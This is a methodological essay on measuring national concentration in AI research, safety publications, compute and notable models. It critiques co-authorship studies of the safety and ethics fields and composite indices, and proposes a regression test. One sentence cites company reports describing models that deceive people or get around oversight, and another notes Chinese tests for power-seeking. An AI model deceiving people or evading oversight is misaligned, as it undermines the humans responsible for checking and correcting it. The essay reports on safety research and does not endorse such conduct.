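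ETO counts 56,000 articles over six years, or more than 9,000 a year. Those 600 people would each have had to write 15 a year to produce them all, so most of the articles must come from people outside these organisations, largely at universities.

The tally, by contrast, misses academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. Only one of its 70 or so technical entries is a Chinese group, at Peking University, whereas ETO counts 588 safety articles from Tsinghua University alone, second only to Carnegie Mellon's 646. Neither count is wrong, but a funder who used only the staff tally would conclude that China does almost no technical safety research, and one who used only ETO's count would overlook METR.

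Analysts can use a counting rule other than ETO's. ETO's *Documentation* for a companion dataset describes safety tags that attach to OpenAlex records. Analysts could use these tags to count papers fractionally or to examine joint papers between companies and universities. However, the tags come from the same classifier and don't cover work missing from OpenAlex.

### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

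ETO puts research on controlling advanced AI and research on biased algorithms into one category. Many of the researchers consider these separate fields, AI safety and AI ethics, and researchers in the two have argued for years about whether future catastrophes or present harms deserve more attention. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses co-authorship to measure how far apart the two fields are.

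The study started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. That left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. The study classified authors by the keywords in all their papers. Its network includes the 4,564 people with at least two papers and links any two who have written together.

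The main result is that 83.1% of the links join two people in the same field, a tendency network researchers call homophily. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

These three percentages are consistent only if the network has exactly two groups. If 100 links between safety researchers are 73.5% of all the links that safety researchers have, another 36 go to ethics researchers. If those 36 are 31.8% of the ethics researchers' links, there are 77 links within ethics. The overall share of links within a group is then 177 out of 213, or 83.1%. The same arithmetic reproduces the results for the networks from which Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected authors.

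But 51% of the people in the network have worked on both topics. Leaving them out would have left no links between the fields, because a paper by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would make at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned each mixed author to one side, presumably the one they lean towards. So the 83.1% describes people who mostly lean the same way, and "insular" seems too strong a word when about half of them have worked on both topics.

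To test whether the separation could be due to chance, they compared the real network with two null models. One kept all the links but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The other rewired the links at random but kept each author's number of partners the same. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either null model.

Neither test corrects for the labels coming from the same papers as the links. Suppose everyone has written two papers, one of them jointly, and a coin toss decides the topic of each paper and settles any ties in labelling. Two co-authors would then have the same label 62.5% of the time, because they share the topic of their joint paper, even though nobody prefers their own field. With shuffled labels the figure would be about 50%. The real figure of 83.1% is well above both, so some preference probably exists, but comparing it with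 the shuffled network exaggerates that preference. A fairer test would label each author using only the papers they did not write with the co-author in question.

### The people in between

Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for over 85% of the connections between the fields, but their results table gives this figure for authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors, about 230 people, lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. This measure is a version of betweenness that counts only paths between the two fields and is summed over a group of people.

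Almost any co-authorship network would give a similar number, so it is weak evidence that a few brokers hold the two fields together. The top 5% still lie on 86.4% of the paths when the labels are shuffled and on 77.0% when the links are rewired, because well-connected people are on most of the short paths between any two groups. The 1.7-point difference from the network with shuffled labels is statistically significant but too small to support a claim about safety and ethics in particular.

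Roytburg and Miller also argue that these connections are unusually fragile, because they decay faster than in the null models when the best-connected authors disappear. Their own table shows the reverse:

| Share of safety–ethics paths through the top 5% of authors | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody removed | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 authors removed | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
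| 200 authors removed | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The share falls by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. Homophily rises from 83.1% to 89.7% when the 200 best-connected authors are removed, which is better evidence that these hubs are important because it suggests that they have disproportionately many co-authors in the other field.

Safety and ethics researchers are also closer together than a schism would imply. In the actual network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled network. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs are that close, compared with 23.6% of safety–safety pairs. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety researcher than of a given ethics researcher. A good part of the gap arises because safety researchers form a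 tight group while ethics researchers are scattered.

The network covers people, not countries, so it can't show whether Americans or any other nationality are at its centre. It also excludes preprints because they are unreviewed, many would reappear as conference papers, and finding all the relevant ones would be impractical. These reasons are sensible, but the exclusion affects the two fields unequally. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, point out that AI ethics has two main conferences of its own, while no peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety. New safety work often appears first as a preprint or a blog post. A researcher who links the two fields only through such work is missing from Roytburg and Miller's network.

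Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore built their collection differently. They used all 1,775 papers from the two conferences for ethics. For safety, they added work from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers to an existing set of peer-reviewed papers, for a total of 1,780. They then analyzed the papers' content rather than their authorship, using a language model to score how seriously each paper engages with the other field and how far it combines the two.

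By this measure 95.4% of the papers are "disengaged", and 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field. This agrees with Roytburg and Miller's finding of separation between the fields, and it doesn't depend on co-authorship or on leaving out preprints. The standard is harsh, though, since a paper on why image classifiers fail in bad light has no particular reason to discuss social justice.

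The scoring is also less certain than it looks. At first the model's scores agreed only moderately with the two researchers' scores (a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so part of the improvement comes from the researchers deferring to the model.

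### A narrower field: research on AI bias

Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, studied research on bias in AI systems, which ETO counts as part of safety. They collected 692 papers, nearly all from 2015 onwards, and found that the United States dominates this field far more than it does safety research in general.

First authors based in the United States account for 337 papers (48.7%), compared with 51 for China, 47 for the United Kingdom and 39 for Germany. The Gini coefficient for first-authored papers is 0.78 across the 52 countries with at least one, and including every member of the United Nations would raise it to about 0.94. Counting papers with any author in the United States, rather than only the first, raises the American share to 56%.

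| Papers counted | United States | China | American papers per Chinese paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in computer science, 2024 (Stanford HAI) | 7.3% | 17.8% | 0.4 |
| AI safety, broad definition, 2019–2024 (ETO) | 21% | 12% | 1.7 |
| AI bias, any author (Shrestha and colleagues) | 56% | 9% | 6.5 |
| AI bias, first author (Shrestha and colleagues) | 49% | 7% | 6.6 |
| General methods for fairness, any author (Shrestha and colleagues) | 55% | 1.5% | 37 |

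The ratio in the last row rests on about five Chinese papers, so its exact value means little. But China's share of the papers on bias in language models is 19%, so its share varies widely even within this small field. Shrestha and colleagues worry most about research on general methods, because researchers in medicine and other areas take their definitions and tests of fairness from it. If mostly Americans write those definitions, a system that passes the tests may still treat people badly in Nepal, where several of Shrestha's team are based. They acknowledge that their data don't demonstrate this effect.

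Some of the concentration comes from how they searched. They used databases that favour English-language publications from rich countries, followed citations from one paper to the next, and searched the proceedings of one of the two ethics conferences separately. Each step tends to favour work that is already well known. They think better coverage would shrink the imbalance without reversing it. That seems right for a lead of more than six to one, but much less certain for ETO's lead of 1.7 to one.

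Co-authorship between countries also differs from that in AI research generally, where the United States and China have more joint papers than any other pair. In bias research, the United States has 29 joint papers with the United Kingdom, 17 with Canada, 14 with Germany and 13 with China.

Counting only first authors instead of all authors changes the results more for companies than for countries. Among the leading institutions in general fairness research, Google has 18.6% of all affiliations but 9.6% of first authors. Its staff join many projects that university researchers lead.

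### Safety research in China

China does not always look weak under a narrower definition. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, counts only papers on the safety of the most advanced ("frontier") models, including preprints. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia counted 57 such papers from China in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Concordia had found nearly 15 a month in its spring 2024 report.

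Output has thus almost quadrupled in about two years. Monthly counts are noisy because researchers rush to finish papers before conference deadlines, but noise is unlikely to explain so large a rise. ETO's figures for China average 94 articles a month over 2019–2024. Concordia's number is lower even though it covers a later and busier period, which confirms that most of what ETO counts is not about frontier models.

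The topics have also shifted. By 2024, Chinese researchers were testing whether models seek power or help with chemical or biological weapons, as well as whether they produce toxic or politically sensitive output. There was less work on interpreting how large models function internally.

Most of the groups that do this work are at universities. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes China's frontier developers as generally treating safety as compliance and not a research priority. That may be changing, as ByteDance has set up a new safety department, according to an October brief in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

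### Work that no index holds

A large part of safety work never becomes an article. Developers publish system cards, which accompany new models and describe the tests they went through. Government institutes and independent evaluators write reports on models, and many researchers post results on blogs and forums. Companies also keep some safety research private, as they do with other work on their strongest models. ETO says it cannot know how much hidden research exists or how including it would change its figures.

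Some of the most important evidence is in company reports. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) cites reports by Anthropic and OpenAI when describing models that deceive people or get around oversight. Both companies are missing from ETO's top ten.

Singer and colleagues also describe government work that doesn't appear in journals. The British and American institutes test models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Their Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua. It doesn't seem to test models itself, but three of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some of these tests check for content the government objects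 to, and others check whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. The quality of the evaluations is sometimes unclear. An analyst counting organisations would also have to decide whether to count the association as one or several.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted one kind of unindexed work, the safety results that developers publish for their models. It examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found a published safety result for 31 of them, only nine of which had one by launch day. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813. For the other 13, the company had apparently disclosed something, but no result for that particular model.

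Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are among the nine and are also in ETO's top ten, with 363 safety articles between them, the same number as Google. They are major producers of safety research by number of papers, yet they belong to a group that rarely publishes safety results for its own models. The two measures count different work, since a paper usually presents a general method and a safety report gives test results for one product. The people involved may also differ, because company researchers often write papers with academics who have no part in releasing models.

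The SemiAnalysis count measures only disclosure, and the companies may have run tests in private. It also gives a minor update the same weight as a flagship model. Since it covers only Chinese developers, it can't show whether American companies publish results for a larger share of their releases.

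## The cases on one scale, and a way to measure concentration

Papers, researchers, models and chips are counted in different units, but the effective number of countries puts them on one scale. It requires only each country's share of a fixed total, which is available for four of the six cases. The cells for the other two are blank because the measures of world science describe links between countries, and the counts of AI safety articles don't add up to a fixed total.

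| Case | Leading country | Top-two share | Effective number of countries | Date | Counting rule | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World science | United States | – | – | 2024 | Joint papers, weighted betweenness | Conference papers |
| AI papers | China | 42% | 6–9 | 2024 | Whole, by address | 39% of papers have no country |
| AI papers | China | At least 48% | About 6 | 2025 | Fractional, by address | About half of papers have no affiliation |
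| AI researchers | China | 75% | 2.9–3.5 | 2025 | One credit per person, by workplace | Anyone without a paper at NeurIPS |
| Notable models | United States | 90% | 2.3 | 2025 | Whole, by address | At least 6 of 95 models |
| AI compute | United States | 82% | 1.8–1.9 | Added since 2022 | By location | Smuggled chips, in part |
| AI compute | United States | At least 76% | 1.1–2.0 | End of 2025 | By ownership | Smuggled chips, smaller Chinese chip makers |
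| AI safety articles | United States | – | – | 2019–2024 | Whole, by address | Articles without a country, unpublished work |

### The arithmetic

Notable models are the simplest case. In Stanford HAI's count for 2025, seven countries and territories share 89 credits. The United States has 50, China 30, South Korea five, and four others one each:

*H* = (50² + 30² + 5² + 4 × 1²) / 89² = 3,429 / 7,921 = 0.433

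*N* = 1 / 0.433 = 2.3

The chart gives no country for at least six of the year's 95 models, but this gap hardly changes the effective number. With exactly six missing, the number falls to 2.2 if all are American and rises to 2.6 if they come from six countries not already counted.

Epoch AI puts the United States' share of compute at 72% and China's at about 10%. Together they contribute 0.72² + 0.10² = 0.528 to the Herfindahl index. If many tiny holders share the other 18%, they add almost nothing, and the effective number is 1.89. If no other country has more than China, the most concentrated possibility is one country with 10% and another with 8%, which adds 0.016 to the index and lowers the effective number to 1.84.

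Smuggled chips could change this, because customs records may place them in the wrong country. The top of Epoch's range for smuggled chips is 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or about 8% of the world total. If all of them are in China but recorded in the United States, the US share falls to 64%, China's rises to 18%, and the effective number is at most 2.3. If they are recorded in third countries, the effective number stays at about 1.8.

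By ownership, five American companies have 71% and Chinese companies just over 5%. The other 24% could all belong to American firms such as CoreWeave and xAI, or it could be scattered over many countries, so the range is wide. We can't add a row by use yet because the estimates for the two countries don't cover comparable users.

Ma and Yang put China's share of researchers at 40.6% and the United States' at 34.2%. The squares of these shares add up to 0.282. The effective number of countries, which is one divided by the sum of all the squared shares, is therefore 3.5 if the remaining quarter is spread widely and 2.9 if it is all in one country.

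Concentration is harder to measure for the papers, because some have no known country. Among those that do, China has 29.2%, India 12.4% and the United States 12.0%. If no other country has more than the United States, the effective number is between 5.9 and 8.7. That range holds only if addresses are missing about equally often everywhere. If all the papers without a country were Chinese, the effective number could be as low as 2.8, and if they came from a great many small producers, it could be as high as 23. In the fractional count, the top-two share is a minimum, because the second-largest country has at least the United States' 12.0%.

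ETO's safety figures look similar, but ETO divides by the number of articles rather than country credits. A joint US–China article therefore counts in both countries' shares, while articles without a country stay in the total, so the 21% and 12% can't go into a Herfindahl index. For world science, the American share of output in 2018 (16.5%) is only one term of the index's sum.

The effective number falls from six or more for papers to about three for researchers, 2.3 for models and under two for chips. Some of this could be the result of selection, since a curated list of notable models is likely to be more concentrated than a list of all models. The 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024 are a fair comparison because that list is about as long and as selective. The ten countries and territories that Stanford HAI charts have 155 credits, including 46 for the United States, 41 for China,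 15 for Hong Kong and 14 for Australia, which gives an effective number of 5.4. So selection alone doesn't produce a figure like 2.3, though the comparison is imperfect because papers with authors in several countries spread the credits around, while companies build most notable models alone.

### Whether papers come before models

China is the best evidence that papers are an early sign of capability. Its share of AI papers pulled clearly ahead of the American share after 2017, when Chinese developers still had few notable models. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States produced 61 notable models in 2023 and China 15. By 2025 the figures were 50 and 30, so China had gone from a quarter of the American number to three-fifths in two years. Its share of the world's compute was falling at the time, so it is hard to attribute the rise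 to chips. In 2018, China's share of papers would have been a better guide than its chips to whether its models would catch up.

I don't think the list of models can bear all of that weight, however.

Epoch AI notes that Chinese models were historically less likely to make its list of notable models, so part of the rise may come from changes in which models get noticed. The 2023 and 2025 figures also come from different snapshots of the list, which Epoch keeps revising.

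India is the best evidence on the other side. In 2024 it had 7.6% of AI papers, slightly more than the United States, which had 7.3%. Yet India is absent from Stanford HAI's chart of notable models for 2025, which includes countries with a single model. The chart covers only selected places, and at least six models come from places it leaves out, so India may have a few, but it can't have anything close to 50.

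The evidence is mixed on whether quality matters more than volume. Fattorini and colleagues rank India first in the world for citations of AI conference papers in 2023, but India had only four of the 100 most-cited publications of 2024. Counting only those top papers would explain India's position but create new exceptions. Australia had 14 of them and doesn't appear on the chart of notable models, while South Korea had five notable models and doesn't appear among the ten places charted for top papers.

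One could also reply that India is merely late. The Indian company Sarvam AI has since trained two models from scratch in India, using compute from the government's IndiaAI Mission. *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the larger one a score of 18 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 8 for Sarvam's previous model, which was based on one from the French developer Mistral. Perhaps models follow papers by ten years in China and by fifteen in India. But that explanation can't be tested unless the delay is fixed in advance. The Sarvam case also fits the opposite view, since India had the researchers for years and the government compute was new.

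The United Arab Emirates seems to have developed notable AI models without first publishing a large share of AI papers. Fattorini and colleagues credit it with a significant number of notable models in 2023, while all of the Middle East and North Africa accounted for only 4.3% of AI papers in 2024.

### Stanford's composite index and its weights

An obvious way to deal with measures that disagree is to average them. The Global AI Vibrancy Tool, from the Stanford team behind the AI Index, does this for 36 countries. It combines 42 indicators in eight "pillars", ranging from research to public opinion. Fattorini and colleagues describe its three-step calculation.

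Each indicator first becomes a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

A pillar's score is the weighted average of its indicators, and the index is the weighted average of the pillars. The United States had 61 notable models in 2023 and scores 100 on that indicator. China had 15, which gives it a score of about 25 if at least one country had none.

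Four senior members of the team each set weights between 0 and 10, and the tool uses the median. Research and development has a weight of 10, the economy 8, infrastructure 6, and policy and governance 4. Responsible AI, education and public opinion have 2 each, and diversity has 1. The weights total 35. The team considered education and responsible AI important but gave them low weights because the data cover some countries better than others.

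Multiplying the weights through shows how much each indicator counts in the end:

| Indicator | Share of its pillar | Pillar's share of the index | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI journal and conference papers | 14/70 | 10/35 | 5.7% |
| Citations of those papers | 15/70 | 10/35 | 6.1% |
| Notable models | 9/70 | 10/35 | 3.7% |
| Computing capacity of listed supercomputers | 10/37 | 6/35 | 4.6% |
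| Median internet speed | 8/37 | 6/35 | 3.7% |

Internet speed counts as much as notable models in the index, and papers and their citations count more than three times as much. The supercomputer figures come from the TOP500 ranking, and Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI data centres are missing. In 2023 the United States scored 70.06 and China 40.17. The American lead of 46 notable models accounts for less than three points of the gap.

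First place hardly depends on the weights. China led the world in AI papers in 2023, so it scores 100 on both paper counts. If the United States scores about 41 on them, based on the ratio of the two countries' papers in Stanford HAI's 2024 figures, paper counts would need about 37% of the total weight, up from 6%, for China to come first.

Fattorini and colleagues warn, however, that slight changes in weights can move countries in the middle and lower tiers. Only nine points separated the United Kingdom in third place (27.21) from Singapore in tenth (18.15), and Britain was 1.67 points ahead of India. Removing the education pillar would put India third if Britain's education score is more than 29 points above India's. That is quite possible, since Britain has the most AI study programmes and so scores at least 46 on that pillar.

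Successive releases have also ranked the same year differently. An earlier version of the paper, *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), puts the United Arab Emirates fourth and India fifth for 2023.

| Release | United Kingdom, rank for 2023 | India, rank for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier 2024 version | 3 | 5 |
| November 2024 | 3 | 4 |
| November 2025 | 6 | 7 |

The last row comes from Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US and China*, which reports that India rose from seventh in 2023 to third in 2024. Comparison with the earlier releases shows a rise from fourth to third instead. Changes in the weights don't necessarily explain the difference, because *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) also revised the set of indicators.

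Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* lets users change every weight, and it suits a reader who wants a general impression of a country. It can't show whether a country's output of papers predicts its output of models, because it adds the two together. It also fills in missing data with the median of the other countries, which makes a country with no data look average.

### Five measures, kept apart

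A better design would measure concentration separately for people, papers, compute, models and safety work, and apply the same two or more attribution rules to each.

| Measure | By location | By ownership | Bounds for missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Country where the person works | Headquarters of the employer | Sampling error; authors without a known employer |
| Papers (fractional) | Address on the paper | Headquarters of the institution | All or none of the papers without an address |
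| Compute | Country where the chip stands | Headquarters of the owner, and separately of the user | 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents |
| Models | Country where the developer's team works | Headquarters of the developer | All or none of the models without a country |
| Safety work | Address on the paper or report | Headquarters of the author's employer | Indexed articles only, or also reports and blog posts |

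Compute needs the third rule because most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) points out. Foreign cloud computing counts only as use. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves it out because those chips never enter China.

The bounds replace the median that the Vibrancy Tool puts into empty cells. For each country, an analyst calculates the lowest and highest share that the missing data allow, and says that one country leads another only if its lowest share is above the other's highest. The American lead in compute easily meets this strict standard, and so does the lead in notable models, if about six models have no country assigned. China's lead in papers does not meet it, because China's share could be anywhere from 18% to 57%, which overlaps with the American range of 7% to 47%. China's lead in researchers also fails if the margin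 of error is the full seven points, since the two countries are 6.4 points apart.

Worst-case bounds are often too pessimistic, so they don't mean that nobody knows whether China publishes more AI papers than the United States. An analyst can narrow the bounds by looking up a random sample of the papers without an address. If 30% of 400 such papers turned out to be Chinese, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points, and China's share of all AI papers would lie between about 28% and 31%. Looking up 400 papers by hand would take one person perhaps two weeks, which seems little work for a figure that governments quote so often.

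For safety work, the bounds matter most for the organisations that outsiders care about most. A count of indexed articles ranks OpenAI and Anthropic below IBM, but adding system cards and reports would change that order. The design should therefore include both the narrow and the broad list, side by side.

### Why organisations should be the unit

With two countries, any two measures have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, because a straight line always fits two points. More years of data don't help much, since almost everything about Chinese technology rose over the same period. China's share of AI patents went from under 20% to 74% in about a decade, according to Stanford HAI. Patents would have tracked the rise of Chinese models as well as papers did, but by that measure China should now be far ahead of the United States. Adding the five other places with notable models in 2025 gives seven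 points, four of which have the same value.

Organisations offer more variety. Twenty of them account for nearly all of the notable models of 2025. OpenAI has 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic seven and xAI five, and the effective number of organisations is 10 or 11, compared with 2.3 countries. (The count includes DeepMind under Google, so the attribution problem exists here too.)

A sample of only those 20 successful developers can't show what distinguishes them from companies that had many co-authors but never built a strong model. The sample should instead come from an earlier date and include everyone who might have succeeded, for example every company with at least 20 AI papers or a large computing cluster in 2021. Universities need a separate analysis because they are central in co-authorship networks but produced only one notable model by themselves in 2025. Mixing them with companies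 would make centrality look harmful for reasons unrelated to collaboration.

A laboratory founded in 2023 has no earlier position in any network, but its staff do. The team behind DeepSeek, for example, had published from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University and Tsinghua. An analyst could therefore give a new company the average centrality of its first researchers in the years before they joined. The analyst should run the test with both the company's own centrality and that of its staff.

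### Testing centrality once compute is known

Suppose there are four companies. Two have a lot of compute and two have little.

| Company | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Co-authoring partners | Notable models three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 100,000 | 40 | 10 |
| X | 100,000 | 20 | 10 |
| Y | 10,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 10,000 | 0 | 2 |

The number of partners a company has correlates at 0.7 with its number of later models, but adds nothing to the prediction once compute is known. W has 20 more partners than X, and Y has 20 more than Z, but the two companies in each pair have the same number of models. Partners and models correlate because rich companies have both more chips and more collaborators.

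With real data, a regression makes this comparison for many companies at once:

*M*ᵢ = *a* + *b* × *C*ᵢ + *c* × log *K*ᵢ + *d* × *P*ᵢ + error

*M*ᵢ is a measure of company *i*'s models in, say, 2024–2025. *C*ᵢ is its centrality in 2021, *K*ᵢ its compute in 2021 and *P*ᵢ its number of papers in that year. The equation includes papers because large publishers tend to be central. The coefficient of interest is *b*, which shows whether two companies with equal compute and output differ later if one was more central. Compute must come from the same year as centrality because a well-connected company may find it easier to recruit and to raise money for chips, and controlling for the chips it bought afterwards would hide that advantage.

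Two of the obvious choices for *M* would spoil the test. Epoch AI can list a model as notable because its paper has more than 1,000 citations. Well-connected authors probably collect citations more easily, so centrality would help to predict notability even if it had no effect on capability. Epoch AI also has a narrower category, frontier models, defined as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released, so compute would predict membership almost by definition. Scores on independent tests would be better or, failing that, a count of only the models that were the best on some benchmark at release.

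Compute is the weakest part of the data. Epoch AI's estimates of what each developer uses cover only five American companies, and its ownership data put all mainland Chinese buyers into one category. Pilz and colleagues list individual machines, but their coverage varies between companies, which affects company totals more than country shares. The best substitute at present may be the training compute of the largest model each company had released by 2021. Epoch's database gives this figure for many models, but the analyst would have to leave out any estimate that Epoch inferred from benchmark scores.

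### Which result would count as failure

Before looking at the data, the analyst should decide how large an effect would be useful. A reasonable threshold is a partial correlation of 0.3 between centrality and later models, after removing the influence of compute and papers. At that level, centrality explains about 9% of the variation that compute and papers leave unexplained. A weaker correlation would hardly help a government that already knows who has the chips.

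The number of companies determines whether the test can give an answer. The approximate 95% ranges are:

| Companies | Range if the result is 0.4 | Range if the result is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.08 to 0.73 | −0.43 to 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.13 to 0.61 | −0.24 to 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.22 to 0.55 | −0.15 to 0.25 |

With 20 companies, a result of 0.4 is compatible with no relationship, and a result of 0.05 is compatible with a strong one. With 100, a result of 0.05 puts the whole range below 0.3. That would be a failure, because centrality wouldn't help predict who will build strong models once compute is known. A range that includes both 0 and 0.3 is inconclusive, so it counts as neither a failure nor a success.

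The test would also fail if the sign of *b* depended on choices unrelated to collaboration. If *b* is positive when DeepMind counts as part of Google and negative when it counts separately, or if it changes sign between the lowest and highest estimates of compute, the measure isn't reliable enough to use.

*b* could also be clearly negative. Microsoft Research Asia leads the companies in joint papers at two large conferences, while OpenAI isn't among the top ten, so companies may stop writing with outsiders as they get closer to the frontier. Centrality would then predict later AI models, but in the opposite direction from what we would expect if AI resembled the core of world science.
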